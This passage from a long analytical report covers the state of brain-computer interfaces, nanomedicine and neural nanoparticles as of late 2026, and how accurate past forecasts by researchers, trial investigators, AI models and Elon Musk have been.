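The improvement without the glove is more surprising. After three months, 20 of the 32 (62.5%) had gained at least six points with their bare hands, and after six months 22 (68.8%) had. Neuracle suggests that repeatedly intending a movement and then feeling the hand perform it helps the nervous system recover. Spontaneous recovery is a poor explanation, since participants' condition had to have been stable for at least six months. But the hospital's president says that patients in this research needed six hours of training a day for over a month to get good results, and because everyone in the trial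 had the implant, nobody knows how much they would have gained from the same training without surgery.

Surgeons at Huashan implanted the first commercial NEO on 13 July, four months after the approval. The patient had been injured in a car crash ten years earlier. Fudan University's *World's First* (2026) reports that the brain signals were clear and the patient was stable. The announcement came five days after the operation, too early to show any benefit.

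NEO is approved but not in routine use. A supplementary insurance scheme in Shanghai covers it, but Huxiu reports that the price and how much of it patients would pay are still unclear. Other hospitals would need surgeons, rehabilitation staff, and engineers who can adjust the decoder. More than 3.7 million people in China have spinal cord injuries, but NEO suits only a small fraction of them. The trial, for example, required participants to have some remaining movement in the shoulder and arm.

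### What the United States has permitted

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implanted BCI. The aim is to let people with paralysis control computers and other digital devices, and the company says people with ALS may be eligible.

This permission does not allow Neuralink to sell its implant. The FDA normally authorises such studies through an investigational device exemption. NZ Herald quotes the agency as saying that this exemption generally lets a company begin a study "in patients who fit the inclusion criteria". Silverman writes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) that even a successful trial would not lead automatically to approval. Neuralink's announcement did not give the number of participants, the length of the trial or a completion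 date, so a forecaster cannot yet estimate when the company might apply for approval.

Neuralink has moved quickly through the earlier stages. It reports that its first participant had surgery in January 2024 and that only three people had implants a year later, so it has added more than 27 since then. These people are still participants in feasibility studies.

Its American competitors are mostly at that stage too. *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders* (2026) lists Synchron as preparing a pivotal trial after finishing its early feasibility studies. With FDA permission, Paradromics began recruiting in 2025 for an early feasibility study of an implant meant to restore speech and control a computer. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that lies on the brain's surface. Xing and colleagues note that two recent reports on surface arrays with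 1,024 channels cover only short use during surgery, so they provide little evidence of how such an array would perform over several years.

### Why the simplest version came first

About 28 years passed between the first human recordings and the first approval. The approved device, NEO, took less than two and a half years to go from its first patient in October 2023 to approval in March 2026.

A forecaster could have predicted approval far too early or far too late. The earlier neural implants took a median of 11 years to go from first human use to US approval, counting from the later of the possible starting dates. Someone who applied that figure to BCIs in 1998 would have expected an approval in 2009, 17 years too early. High-risk devices in the US typically take eight years to go from feasibility study to approval. Counting eight years from NEO's first patient would have given 2031, more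 than five years too late.

The early BCIs were research tools more than product prototypes. BrainGate participants had a socket in the scalp and usually worked with a research team. Between 2004 and 2021, BrainGate's only substantial hardware changes were the addition of a second array and a wireless transmitter. Performance improved a great deal over those years, but better decoding did not eliminate the need for the socket or give the regulator a standard measure of benefit.

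Neuracle avoided many of these problems by limiting what its device had to do. Electrodes outside the dura do not injure the cortex. Wireless power removes the need for a socket or an implanted battery, and the operation takes little more than an hour. A decoder that only has to recognise grasping can work with eight electrodes. Clinicians already had a standard test of grasping, so the company did not have to win acceptance for a new one. The effect is also large and immediate, so a trial of 32 people is more informative than it would be if the effect were small.

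That trial was smaller than even the average US feasibility study, so other regulators may ask for more evidence. But Europe approved the PRIMA retinal implant after a similarly small trial, so China is not alone in accepting such evidence for severe disabilities.

More generally, the simplest version of a technology usually arrives first because it takes the least work. Suppose five teams are developing BCIs that need 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years of work, depending on how much each is meant to do. The first approval comes in year five, when the most ambitious device is still 20 years away. The first approval date is therefore a good guide only for a plan that could use the first device.

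The first product can be much less advanced than the best existing hardware. Chandrasekaran and colleagues described a Paradromics recording system with 65,536 channels, which had recorded from hundreds of neurons in rats and sheep by 2021. Five years later, the first approved BCI had eight electrodes. A strategist who read about the animal result and expected a similar implant to reach the market first would have chosen the right field but misjudged what kind of device would be approved.

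| What the implant does | Furthest milestone by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closes a glove when the user intends to grasp | Approval, in China only |
| Controls a computer | Permission to start a pivotal trial in the United States |
| Turns attempted speech into words | First human use |
| Produces a sense of touch by stimulating the cortex | First human use |
| Improves memory or reasoning in healthy people | None |

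NEO's approval should still shorten the wait for some of the others, because surgeons, hospitals and regulators will have handled a similar product before. Neuracle plans to use the same platform for people who have had strokes and for decoding finer movements and language, and a related implant for epilepsy is already in a late-stage trial. But NEO's eight electrodes sit outside the dura and may not pick up enough detail for fluent speech.

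### Healthy users and information sent into the brain

No implanted BCI has shown a cognitive benefit in a healthy person. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that companies were testing their devices only in people with severe medical conditions. Neuralink hoped to implant a healthy person by 2030. Even if it does, a separate trial would be needed to show that the implant improved the person's thinking.

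Faster decoding would not by itself produce such an improvement. A BCI that reads attempted speech or movement gives people a new way to express what they have already decided to say or do. People who can talk and type already have good ways to do this, and nothing in the decoding studies suggests that users remember more or reason better.

Sending information into the brain is at an earlier stage than reading information from it. Researchers can stimulate the part of the cortex that handles touch, and participants report pressure, squeezing, tapping or vibration that seems to come from the hand. These sensations help them move objects faster with a robotic arm, because they can tell when it has gripped something. In one experiment, a participant identified objects he touched with a virtual hand. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the sensations were still not completely natural.

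These effects can last for years. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received more than 170 million pulses of touch stimulation between them, over periods of 2 to 10 years. The current needed to produce a sensation rose slowly, but stimulation still worked in the person followed for ten years. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the current stopped, usually for less than ten seconds and never painfully. The sessions were short and closely supervised, and totaled 623 hours across the five people, so they don't show that a device could safely stimulate the brain all day.

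Some newer systems combine reading brain activity with stimulation. Nature Asia reports on a "double neural bypass" by Chad Bouton and colleagues, tested in a 42-year-old man with no movement or feeling below his injury. The system decodes his intention to move and stimulates both his spinal cord and the touch area of his brain. The information it sends to his brain is still a simple sensation related to his hand. Nobody has used an implant to give a person knowledge or a skill they had not learned in the ordinary way.

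## What became of nanomedicine and nanorobots that worked in animals?

Brain surgery is probably the main reason a healthy person would refuse an implanted BCI. An injection of tiny particles that did the same job would remove much of that objection, and nanomedicine already has products that hundreds of millions of people have received. But people use the name for three different technologies:

- Drug carriers are particles that transport a medicine through the body. Doctors have used them since 1995.
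- Neural particles and chips turn a magnetic field or light into an electric current that makes nearby nerve cells fire. They have worked in animals.
- Nanorobots, as most people imagine them, would find their own way through the body and act on what they detect there. The existing ones are animal prototypes that do only a small part of this.

A drug carrier's job ends when it releases the drug, but a particle that stimulates neurons has to settle beside the right cells, stay there, receive power through the skull and keep working without harming the tissue. Thirty years of work on drug carriers has tested almost none of this, so the approval of another carrier should hardly change a forecast for neural particles.

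### Drug carriers since Doxil

Doxil encloses doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, in fatty bubbles called liposomes. Its approval in 1995 showed that a tiny carrier could make a drug less toxic to patients, according to *The Translational Paradox of Cancer Nanomedicine* (Jankowska, Szeleszczuk and Pisklak, 2026). In mice, carriers often concentrate a drug in the tumour and slow its growth more than the plain drug does. In patients, the benefit is more often milder side effects or a modest delay before the cancer grows again, and they seldom live much longer.

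Lin and Komperda (2026) report in *Autonomous Nanomedicine* that Doxil, an approved carrier for doxorubicin, damages the heart less than the plain drug, but that in most settings patients live about as long on either. Abraxane, another approved carrier, attaches the drug paclitaxel to a blood protein. This avoids a solvent that causes allergic reactions, but makes the drug only modestly more effective. Both drugs had already worked in patients, so neither product depended on an untested drug.

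Regulators have approved a few dozen nanomedicines across all diseases. For cancer, *Recent advances in cancer nanomedicine* (Younas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 15 approvals worldwide and more than 80 other products in over 200 active trials. *Revolutionizing tumor diagnosis and treatment* reports 14 approvals, most of them liposomes, but counts only drugs that travel through the whole body.

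These counts do not give a success rate of 15 in 95, because 80 of the products are still in trials and the counts leave out products that companies have abandoned. Lin and Komperda write that cancer nanomedicines succeed in trials much less often than ordinary drugs, but their chart of the losses is illustrative and does not track a defined group of products.

Nanomedicine has produced many more published studies than products. One analysis, which looked only at how much of a dose reaches tumours, drew on 297 studies, about 20 for every approved cancer nanomedicine.

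More sophisticated carriers have done worse so far. Many laboratories coat their particles with a ligand, a molecule that sticks to something on the surface of cancer cells. Younas and colleagues report that no carrier of this kind has reached the market. BIND-014, a particle carrying the drug docetaxel, reached its target in animals, and some patients in its first trial responded. But Lin and Komperda cite it as a particle that targeted well but did not bring a correspondingly large benefit. It may have released too little drug inside the cells, or too few cells may have carried the target. CRLX101, which did not use a ligand, had excellent results in animals but disappointing results in a phase 2 trial for ovarian cancer.

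### How much of the dose reaches a tumour

Researchers often measure delivery as the percentage of the injected dose that ends up in the tumour. Three analyses have pooled such measurements from animals:

| Studies pooled | Median share of the dose in the tumour |
|---|---|
| 117 publications, 2005 to 2015 | 0.7% |
| 376 datasets from 200 studies of mice | 0.76% |
| 534 datasets from 297 studies, 2005 to 2021 | 0.67% |

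Many of the same studies appear in more than one analysis, so the agreement between analyses is weaker evidence than it seems. The largest analysis also found no improvement over time, despite years of work on the size, charge and coating of particles. Its median was 0.74% for studies up to 2018 and 0.52% for later ones, a fall that could be due to chance (P = 0.086).

The percentage is easy to misread because it depends on the tumour's size relative to the body. If a 25-gram mouse had a 0.25-gram tumour, a drug that spread evenly through the body would put 1% of the dose in the tumour. A tumour with 0.7% of the dose would therefore have a slightly lower concentration than the average for the whole animal. At the same relative concentration, a 70-gram tumour in a 70-kilogram person would contain only 0.07% of the dose, a tenth of the mouse figure, even though the drug targeted the tumour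 equally well.

Price and colleagues, whose criticism Lin and Komperda summarise, prefer to compare exposure, which is the concentration added up over time. They calculate that the median tumour received about 40% as much exposure as the blood. This figure and the 0.7% can both be correct. The total amount delivered is still low, but 0.7% makes it sound as if the drug almost entirely misses the tumour. The tumour may still receive enough of a potent drug to matter, so there is no single percentage below which a carrier must fail.

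The liver is one of the main places where particles that miss the tumour end up. Immune cells there, called Kupffer cells, remove foreign particles from the blood. One team gave mice about a trillion nanoparticles, enough to overwhelm these cells, and up to 12% of the dose then reached the tumour. Lin and Komperda take this as evidence that the barrier is an engineering problem. The result shows that the barrier can be lowered in mice, but a patient would have to tolerate far more particles and the temporary loss of some of the liver's filtering.

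### Why mouse tumours flatter the method

Carriers usually rely on the "enhanced permeability and retention" effect. Fast-growing tumours form leaky blood vessels, so particles of roughly 10 to 200 nanometres slip out through the gaps. Tumours also drain fluid poorly, so the particles stay there. Every cancer nanomedicine that Younas and colleagues counted depends on this effect.

In a common mouse experiment, researchers inject human cancer cells into the animal, where they quickly grow into a tumour. Its vessels and supporting tissue differ from those of a human cancer that has developed over years. The mice in an experiment also all have much the same tumour, while in people the leakiness of tumour vessels varies between cancers, between patients and over the course of the disease. It tends to be greater in soft-tissue sarcomas than in dense pancreatic tumours. A trial that enrols every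 patient with a given cancer may therefore include many whose tumours let in few particles.

Differences in blood cause a second mismatch between mice and people. Within minutes of an injection, blood proteins stick to the particle and form a layer called the protein corona, and cells then respond to this layer as well as to the particle's designed surface. The corona can cover a ligand or mark the particle for removal. Identical particles form different coronas in mouse and human blood, with limited overlap in the proteins, so a particle that reaches the tumour in a mouse may go to the liver in a person.

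Many patients also have antibodies against polyethylene glycol (PEG), the polymer that coats Doxil and many other carriers, because it is an ingredient in many everyday products. Jankowska and colleagues explain that these antibodies can make the body clear repeated doses faster. Tests in laboratory mice that have never been exposed to PEG don't reveal this problem.

These mismatches are specific to carriers that travel through the blood, and they add to the general reasons why mouse results fail in people. They also apply to neural particles intended for injection into a vein.

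### Lipid nanoparticles and the mRNA vaccines

Lipid nanoparticles are the best counterexample to a pessimistic view of nanomedicine. They carry RNA, which the body's enzymes quickly destroy if it is unprotected. A modern particle has four ingredients: a helper lipid, cholesterol, a lipid attached to PEG, and an ionisable lipid, whose electric charge changes with acidity. Cells take the particle into a small acidic compartment, where the ionisable lipid gains a charge and helps the RNA escape into the rest of the cell, where it can work.

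Lipid nanoparticles reached routine use in healthy people with the covid-19 vaccines, which no neural implant has come close to doing. The RNA in these vaccines is messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. The first emergency authorisation came in 2020, 11 months after the release of the virus's genetic sequence. Lin and Komperda treat those 11 months as a sign that trial and error is slow even with enormous resources. But 11 months is very fast compared with the ten-year median that Ineichen and colleagues found for successful treatments.

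The work behind it took much longer. Lin and Komperda count four decades of optimisation, mostly by trial and error. In what was arguably the first demonstration, Jon Wolff and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1990 that mouse muscle injected with mRNA made the intended protein. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman then spent years finding chemical changes to the RNA's building blocks that stop the immune system from attacking it. Chemists screened hundreds of ionisable lipids to find the ones in the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines.

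Regulators had already approved a medicine that used lipid nanoparticles, patisiran (sold as Onpattro). It treats hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a faulty protein from the liver builds up and damages nerves and other tissue. The particles carry a short RNA that blocks production of the protein. Patisiran reached patients in 2018, after about two decades of work on the particles, and its benefit was large.

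So the lag was 11 months, two decades, three decades or four, depending on the starting point. A forecaster would have been right to expect a wait of decades in 1990, but a much shorter wait than usual in January 2020, when people had already received lipid nanoparticles safely and factories could make them. Neural particles are closer to where lipid nanoparticles were in 1990, since nobody has yet shown that people can safely carry them in the brain.

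The vaccines also had the advantage of not needing to reach a difficult target. The particles act near the injection site, in nearby lymph nodes and in the liver, and a small amount of protein is enough because the immune system amplifies the response. Patisiran's target is the liver, where particles tend to go anyway, so the clearance that ruins delivery to a tumour helps it. Neither the vaccines nor patisiran required particles to leave the blood and settle next to chosen cells in the brain.

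The record of lipid nanoparticles against cancer fits this explanation fairly well. mRNA-4157, an individualised mRNA treatment, trains the immune system to recognise a patient's own tumour. In a randomised phase 2b trial of people whose melanoma had been surgically removed, adding it to the drug pembrolizumab lengthened the time before the cancer returned. TKM-080301 carried RNA through the blood to liver cancers to switch off a gene there. Patients tolerated it but did not live long enough to justify developing it further as a single treatment, so getting particles to the right organ is evidently not enough.

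Most approved nanomedicines are liposomes or other lipid particles, according to *Nanomedicine development and clinical translation* (Peng, 2024). A forecaster should therefore apply a smaller discount to a new liver-targeting lipid particle than to the average nanomedicine, and a larger one to a brain-targeting particle made of a new material.

### The DNA nanorobot of 2018

The most famous medical nanorobot is a folded piece of DNA. Li, Jiang and colleagues built it by DNA origami, in which short strands of DNA hold a long one in a chosen shape (*A DNA nanorobot functions as a cancer therapeutic*, 2018). They attached an average of four molecules of thrombin, an enzyme that clots blood, to a flat sheet 90 by 60 nanometres, then rolled the sheet into a tube with the thrombin inside. Strands on the outside bind to nucleolin, a protein on the cells that line tumour blood vessels. This opens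 the tube, and the exposed thrombin clots the blood, which starves the tumour.

Arizona State University's *Cancer-fighting nanorobots seek and destroy tumors* (2018) reports that median survival in mice rose from 20.5 to 45 days, and that tumours disappeared completely in three of eight mice with melanoma. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of complete disappearance between 14% and 69%. Hao Yan, one of the team's leaders, said, "I think we are much closer to real, practical medical applications of the technology," and the team was looking for clinical partners.

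Physics World's *DNA nanobot 'starves' tumours* exaggerated the evidence by describing the nanorobot as working on tumours in both mice and miniature pigs. According to their paper's abstract, Li and colleagues treated tumours only in mice and used the pigs to check safety. The article also reports that the team hoped to finish studies in larger animals and primates in one or two years, by about 2020.

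Almost nine years later, there is no public sign of a human trial of the nanorobot. *Artificial Intelligence Integration With Nanotechnology for Cancer Therapy*, a review from August 2026, still lists it among preclinical studies. The nanorobot has taken longer than the five-year median for treatments that reached people in Ineichen's data. With 1,295 citations, the paper would also fit in Hackam and Redelmeier's group of highly cited animal studies, where about one in ten treatments won approval.

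Production and survival in the blood are both obstacles. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) reported that the researchers wanted cheaper DNA and purer batches before human use. In *Resolving DNA origami structural integrity and pharmacokinetics in vivo*, Wang, Rocamonde-Lago and colleagues (2026) developed a test that gives a signal only if neighbouring strands are still in place. When they injected rod-shaped DNA origami into the veins of mice, the amount of intact structure in the blood fell almost to background level within 20 minutes. A PEG coating did not solve the problem.

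Wang and colleagues tested DNA structures with different shapes from the 2018 nanorobot's, and that nanorobot evidently lasted long enough to cause clots in mouse tumours. But they found that the fluorescent dye usually used to track such structures kept glowing after the structures had disappeared. Earlier studies that relied on dye may therefore have overestimated how long DNA devices survive.

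The термin "robot" overstates what the device can do. It has no motor or computer, drifts with the blood and opens when it touches the right protein. Yan called it "fully autonomous", but the August 2026 review advises caution with the term "nanorobot" because most such devices are not fully autonomous and work only under constrained experimental conditions. Yan also expected it to suit many cancers, reasoning that the blood vessels feeding all solid tumours are "essentially the same". The large differences in delivery between tumour types make that doubtful.

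The experiment is even less relevant to a plan that needs nanorobots in the brain, because the team reported that the nanorobots did not spread there. The team presented this as a safety result, since a clot in the brain could cause a stroke.

DNA structures may reach patients first in a simpler role, as lipid particles did. *Smart nanofluidic systems powered by DNA origami for targeted intracellular delivery* describes vaccines with a DNA origami scaffold that produced two to three times as many antibodies as ordinary formulations in monkeys and other primates.

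Newer demonstrations target the brain. TechSpot's *A Caltech nanorobot got cancer drugs into mouse brains* (2026) and Fox's *Nanobots deliver cancer drugs to the brain* (2026) both report nanorobots that carried chemotherapy past the blood–brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. The nanorobots Fox describes are powered by light, and they slowed tumours in mice, lengthened survival and reduced side effects. Because the robots' job is still to carry a drug, a forecaster should treat this as useful progress on drug delivery in mice, but it provides no evidence about reading or improving thought.

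### Magnetic particles in place of electrodes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the most ambitious attempt so far at a BCI without surgery. It designed its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3) for healthy people, specifically able-bodied soldiers. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* gives the target for a single device as 16 independent channels that can read from and write to 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. That volume is about 1/80,000 of a human brain, although several devices could work together.

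In May 2019 DARPA announced funding for six teams. Four proposed equipment that stays entirely outside the body and works with light, ultrasound, or electric and magnetic fields. The other two, led by the research organisation Battelle and by Rice University, also planned to put something into the brain without surgery. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) placed human trials in the last phase of the four-year programme, so they would have taken place by about 2023.

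Battelle's project, BrainSTORMS, used magnetoelectric particles, which convert magnetic fields into electric ones and vice versa. Battelle planned to inject the particles into the blood and pull them to the right part of the brain with a magnet. A device outside the head would write to the brain by applying a magnetic field, which the particles would turn into an electric field strong enough to make neurons fire. The device would read from the brain by detecting the magnetic signal that the particles produced from the neurons' own electrical activity.

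The early announcements were confident. According to the University of Miami's *Connecting Mind to Machine*, Sakhrat Khizroev and Ping Liang proposed the idea in 2010, and the team ran experiments in cells and rodents during the first phase. The second phase was meant to produce the first working devices within 18 months, ready for clinical studies in the third. Battelle (2020) listed "precise reading and writing to neurons" among the first phase's achievements, but said human testing would depend on reaching the third phase.

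Khizroev and Liang now describe the reading half very differently. *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle-Based Wireless Brain-Computer Interface* (Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper they co-wrote, reports that several independent groups have used the particles to activate neurons in dishes and in live animals, but that recording with them "remains largely theoretical". The 2020 announcement did not define "reading" and may have meant a bench test. Either way, a forecaster who took it at face value would have believed that a two-way interface had passed its first demonstration, when only the stimulating half had solid support.

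DARPA now lists N3 as complete and gives no results, and there is no public sign of a human trial of the particles. This alone is weak evidence of failure. Codon's 2023 survey, *DARPA Neurotechnology*, found that the agency rarely updates its project pages or publicises outcomes, and that the researchers it funds need permission to talk to journalists. The 2026 paper is better evidence because it reports no recording from a human brain, and its authors would have had every reason to mention one.

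The Rice team's schedule slipped in a similar way. Rice University's *Feds fund creation of headset for high-speed brain link* (2019) said the team hoped to show direct communication between two brains within four years. Rice's *Brain-to-brain communication demo receives DARPA funding* (2021) reported that by January 2021 the team had detected and stimulated activity in cells grown in a dish, that rodent tests were next, and that human tests were possible "as early as 2022". That left a year or two to move from cells to rodents to people, which would have been fast even for a treatment that succeeded.

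Other laboratories have strengthened the case for stimulation. In *Magnetoelectric nanodiscs enable wireless transgene-free neuromodulation*, Kim, Kent and colleagues (2024) remotely changed the reward-seeking or movement of mice without altering the animals' genes. But they injected the discs directly into the target areas deep in the brain, so the experiment does not show that particles can get there from a vein. Skoltech's *Biocompatible microparticles remotely stimulate neural impulses in mice* (2026) describes controlling a mouse's heart rate and breathing through the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain down into the chest and abdomen. Sixteen years after Khizroev and Liang's proposal, the published results are still from animals.

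DARPA's money did help other devices reach people. Work on a memory implant began in 2009, and in about a decade it had been tested in more than 40 people with epilepsy. It improved their scores on one picture-memory task by 37%, but nobody turned it into a product. According to Codon, its developers used electrodes and recording equipment that the FDA had already cleared for research, and concentrated on the algorithms. BrainSTORMS had to invent the particle, the delivery method and the external device together, so much more had to work before it could be tested in a person.

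### Circulatronics

Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found another way to get electronics into the brain without surgery, which it calls circulatronics. In a November 2025 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, the group reported attaching chips smaller than a cell to monocytes, white blood cells that move towards inflamed tissue. After being injected into a mouse's vein, the monocytes carried the chips across the blood–brain barrier to an inflamed area. The chips convert light into electricity, and when the researchers shone light on them, the chips stimulated neurons with a precision of about 30 micrometres, roughly the width of a few cells.

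The chips go beyond drug carriers because they still worked as electronic devices after the journey. They also avoid one objection to BrainSTORMS, since the body's own cells steer them. The group hopes to begin human trials within three years, by late 2028.

The mouse experiments showed that the chips can reach an inflamed part of the brain and stimulate cells there, but not that the stimulation treats a disease or that the chips can record brain activity and send it out. The chips also go to wherever there is inflammation rather than to particular circuits, so the stimulation is much less selective than a plan to add knowledge or improve reasoning would require.

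Powering a device with light would also be harder in people. A mouse's skull is thin and its whole brain is within about a centimetre of the surface, while in a person the light would have to pass through a thicker skull and often several centimetres of tissue. DARPA named the scattering and weakening of signals along the way as one of the main difficulties for N3. A device for deep targets might need a different power source, which would make it a different chip from the one that worked in mice.

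Use by healthy people is especially uncertain because the method targets inflammation. A patient's disease may already cause inflammation, but a healthy brain has no inflamed spot to target, and creating one would give up much of the safety that made an injection attractive. The group could use other kinds of cell that seek out other targets, but each would need its own demonstration in animals. A trial that started on time in 2028 would therefore most likely enrol people with an inflammatory brain disease or a brain tumour, and test whether the chips are safe and help them.

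## How accurate were forecasts made from early results?

The MIT group knows the chips best and has set a target of late 2028, but insiders also set DARPA's schedule, which apparently slipped. To judge how far to trust such forecasts, we need cases where someone gave a probability or a date before anyone knew the result.

### Cancer researchers and other people's experiments

For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to forecast the results of six mouse replication studies by the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which had not yet released any results. On average, the respondents gave a 75% chance that a replication would be statistically significant and a 50% chance that it would find an effect as large as the original. Five of the six replications had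 reported results when the paper appeared, and none found a statistically significant effect or one as large as the original.

The Brier score measures the error in such forecasts as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The experts averaged 0.55 when forecasting statistical significance, and only 4% of them did better than 0.25.

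The forecasters could have used a base rate. The drug company Amgen had reported that it could not reproduce 89% of the cancer studies it tried, which suggests forecasting an 11% chance of replication every time. Any low forecast would score well on five straight failures, so the project's final results are a fairer test. Of 25 effects in live animals, three held up. Over those 25, a constant forecast of 11% has a Brier score of 0.11 and a constant forecast of 75% has a score of 0.50, where lower is better.

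Researchers whose own work was close to the study in question scored slightly worse than other experts, though the difference could be due to chance. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Researchers with stronger publication records did better, mainly because they were more pessimistic.

### Investigators and their own trials

Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University then surveyed the leaders of 740 newly registered trials about their own work, in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022). The base rates in the table come from other trials.

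| Event | Average forecast | What happened | Base rate | Investigators' Brier score | Base rate's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result is positive | 60% | 43% of 104 trials | 48% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trial recruits as many patients as planned | 79% | 43% of 281 trials | 54% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Trial finishes collecting its main data on time | 72% | 13% of 536 trials | 27% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

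The investigators were too hopeful about all three events, but by far the most about finishing on time. They had some idea whether their treatments would work. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, there was a 76% chance that the successful trial's leader had given the higher forecast. The same comparison for finishing on time gave 55%, barely better than a coin toss.

Only one in six of the invited investigators replied. The 13% figure also does not measure how long the delays were, because a trial that closed a day late counted as late. Most of the trials tested drugs, many of them already approved for some use. More can go wrong in developing a new kind of implant, so an implant team's schedule is unlikely to be more reliable.

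### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems can make thousands of these forecasts cheaply, but tests on old trials overstate their accuracy. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four language models the records of 675 late-stage cancer trials. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number actually enrolled, which reveals the outcome. The models also recognised many of the trials, producing the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them from the design alone.

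*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used only trials whose results were not yet public at a cutoff date. On the newer of its two question sets, from summer 2025, no method was best on every kind of question. When the question was whether a treatment would significantly beat the alternative, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74% and a small neural network trained on past trials scored 68% (guessing gives 50%). When it was whether a trial would meet a stated goal, GPT-5 scored 58% and the small network again scored 68%. All the large models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

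In preliminary tests, the models' forecasts often improved a little when they were given the results of about 15 similar completed trials, as reference class forecasting would predict. Adding animal and observational studies consistently made the forecasts worse.

The paper also suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the older question set because it remembered results. Its score for meeting a stated goal fell from 80% on that set to 58% on the newer one. But GPT-5's score fell from 78% to 58%, and the paper does not flag GPT-5 as having seen the answers. Both scores may have fallen because the newer questions were harder.

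### Neuralink's dates

In a 2017 interview for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Elon Musk said he expected Neuralink's first product in about four years and use by people with no disability in "about 8 to 10 years". *Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials* (Levy, 2023) lists his statements from 2019 to 2022. Human testing began with one patient in January 2024 (Pringle, 2024, *Elon Musk reveals his Neuralink implanted its first-ever brain chip*).

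The table measures each slip from the end of the period Musk gave, as of early December 2026.

| Statement | Forecast | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years | Nothing on the market | More than 5 years so far |
| 2017 | Usable by people with no disability in 8 to 10 years (2025 to 2027) | No such user | Early end missed, late end not yet due |
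| July 2019 | Permission for human trials by the end of 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 5 months |
| February 2021 | First human trials that year, "if things go well" | First implant in January 2024 | 2 years 1 month |
| April 2022 | First human implant that year, "aspirationally" | January 2024 | 1 year 1 month |
| November 2022 | Device in humans in six months | January 2024 | 8 months |
| 2024 | Hundreds of millions of users within 20 years | Far fewer than 100 people | Not yet due |
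| June 2025 | First implants to restore vision in 6 to 12 months | None announced | About 5 months so far |

The last two forecasts appear in PC Gamer and AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Musk called the first vision implant imminent.

The error hardly changed as a proportion of the wait, so the smaller slips closer to the event don't necessarily show learning. In the four forecasts from 2019 to 2022, the actual wait was between 2.3 and 3.3 times as long as the forecast one. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only four forecasts of a single event by one person. Some of the forecasts were also hopes with conditions attached, so it is a little unfair to call them all broken promises.

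The 2017 interview included a much slower forecast for the same milestone from the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who thought it might take 50 years before people began getting implants for reasons other than disability. The article also reported a trend that supported his forecast. The number of neurons that scientists could record at once had been doubling every 7.4 years, and the record was about 500. At that rate, reaching the million that Neuralink's team wanted would take 11 more doublings, or about 81 years.

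### Kurzweil's nanorobots

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made longer-range forecasts about a more ambitious technology, nanorobots. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that they would be in the bloodstream by the end of the 2020s, and he has since predicted that they will connect the brain to computers in the 2030s. Neither forecast is due yet, so neither can be counted as late.

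The first forecast has three years left, and whether it comes true may depend on how "nanorobot" is defined. If a drug carrier counts, the forecast had already come true in 1995, before he made it. If not, one of the animal prototypes would have to reach people within those three years. The brain forecast looks harder to meet, since recording with particles is still largely theoretical.

### Why developers' dates run early

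A company that needs investors and engineers has more reason to announce a near date than a distant one. Managers may also set tight deadlines to push their staff. In *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk's mysterious brain chip startup*, Kahn and Vanian (2022) describe a culture of "impossible deadlines".

Money and publicity can't be the whole explanation, though. The trial leaders in Kimmelman's survey were unpaid for answering a short questionnaire, and most worked without commercial sponsors, but they still gave a 72% chance to an outcome that happened 13% of the time.

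Even an honest forecaster would make this error by planning for the best case. Suppose a first implant needs a safe battery, a reliable surgical robot, good animal data, a regulator's permission and a willing patient, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on the planned day. The chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The planned date feels realistic because each step is likely to go well, but the project is late two times out of three. Finishing one step early seldom helps, because the project still has to wait for the others.

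Developers also tend to predict when their own work will be finished and treat regulatory approval as a formality. The FDA rejected Neuralink's application in 2022. Xela (2021), a forum post its author updated in 2026, lists the agency's concerns, which were as much about engineering as paperwork: the lithium battery, wires that might migrate through the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device safely. Loupia (2026), in *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, reports that Musk now says the vision implant, too, is ready and waiting only for regulatory approval.

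### What a list of missed promises leaves out

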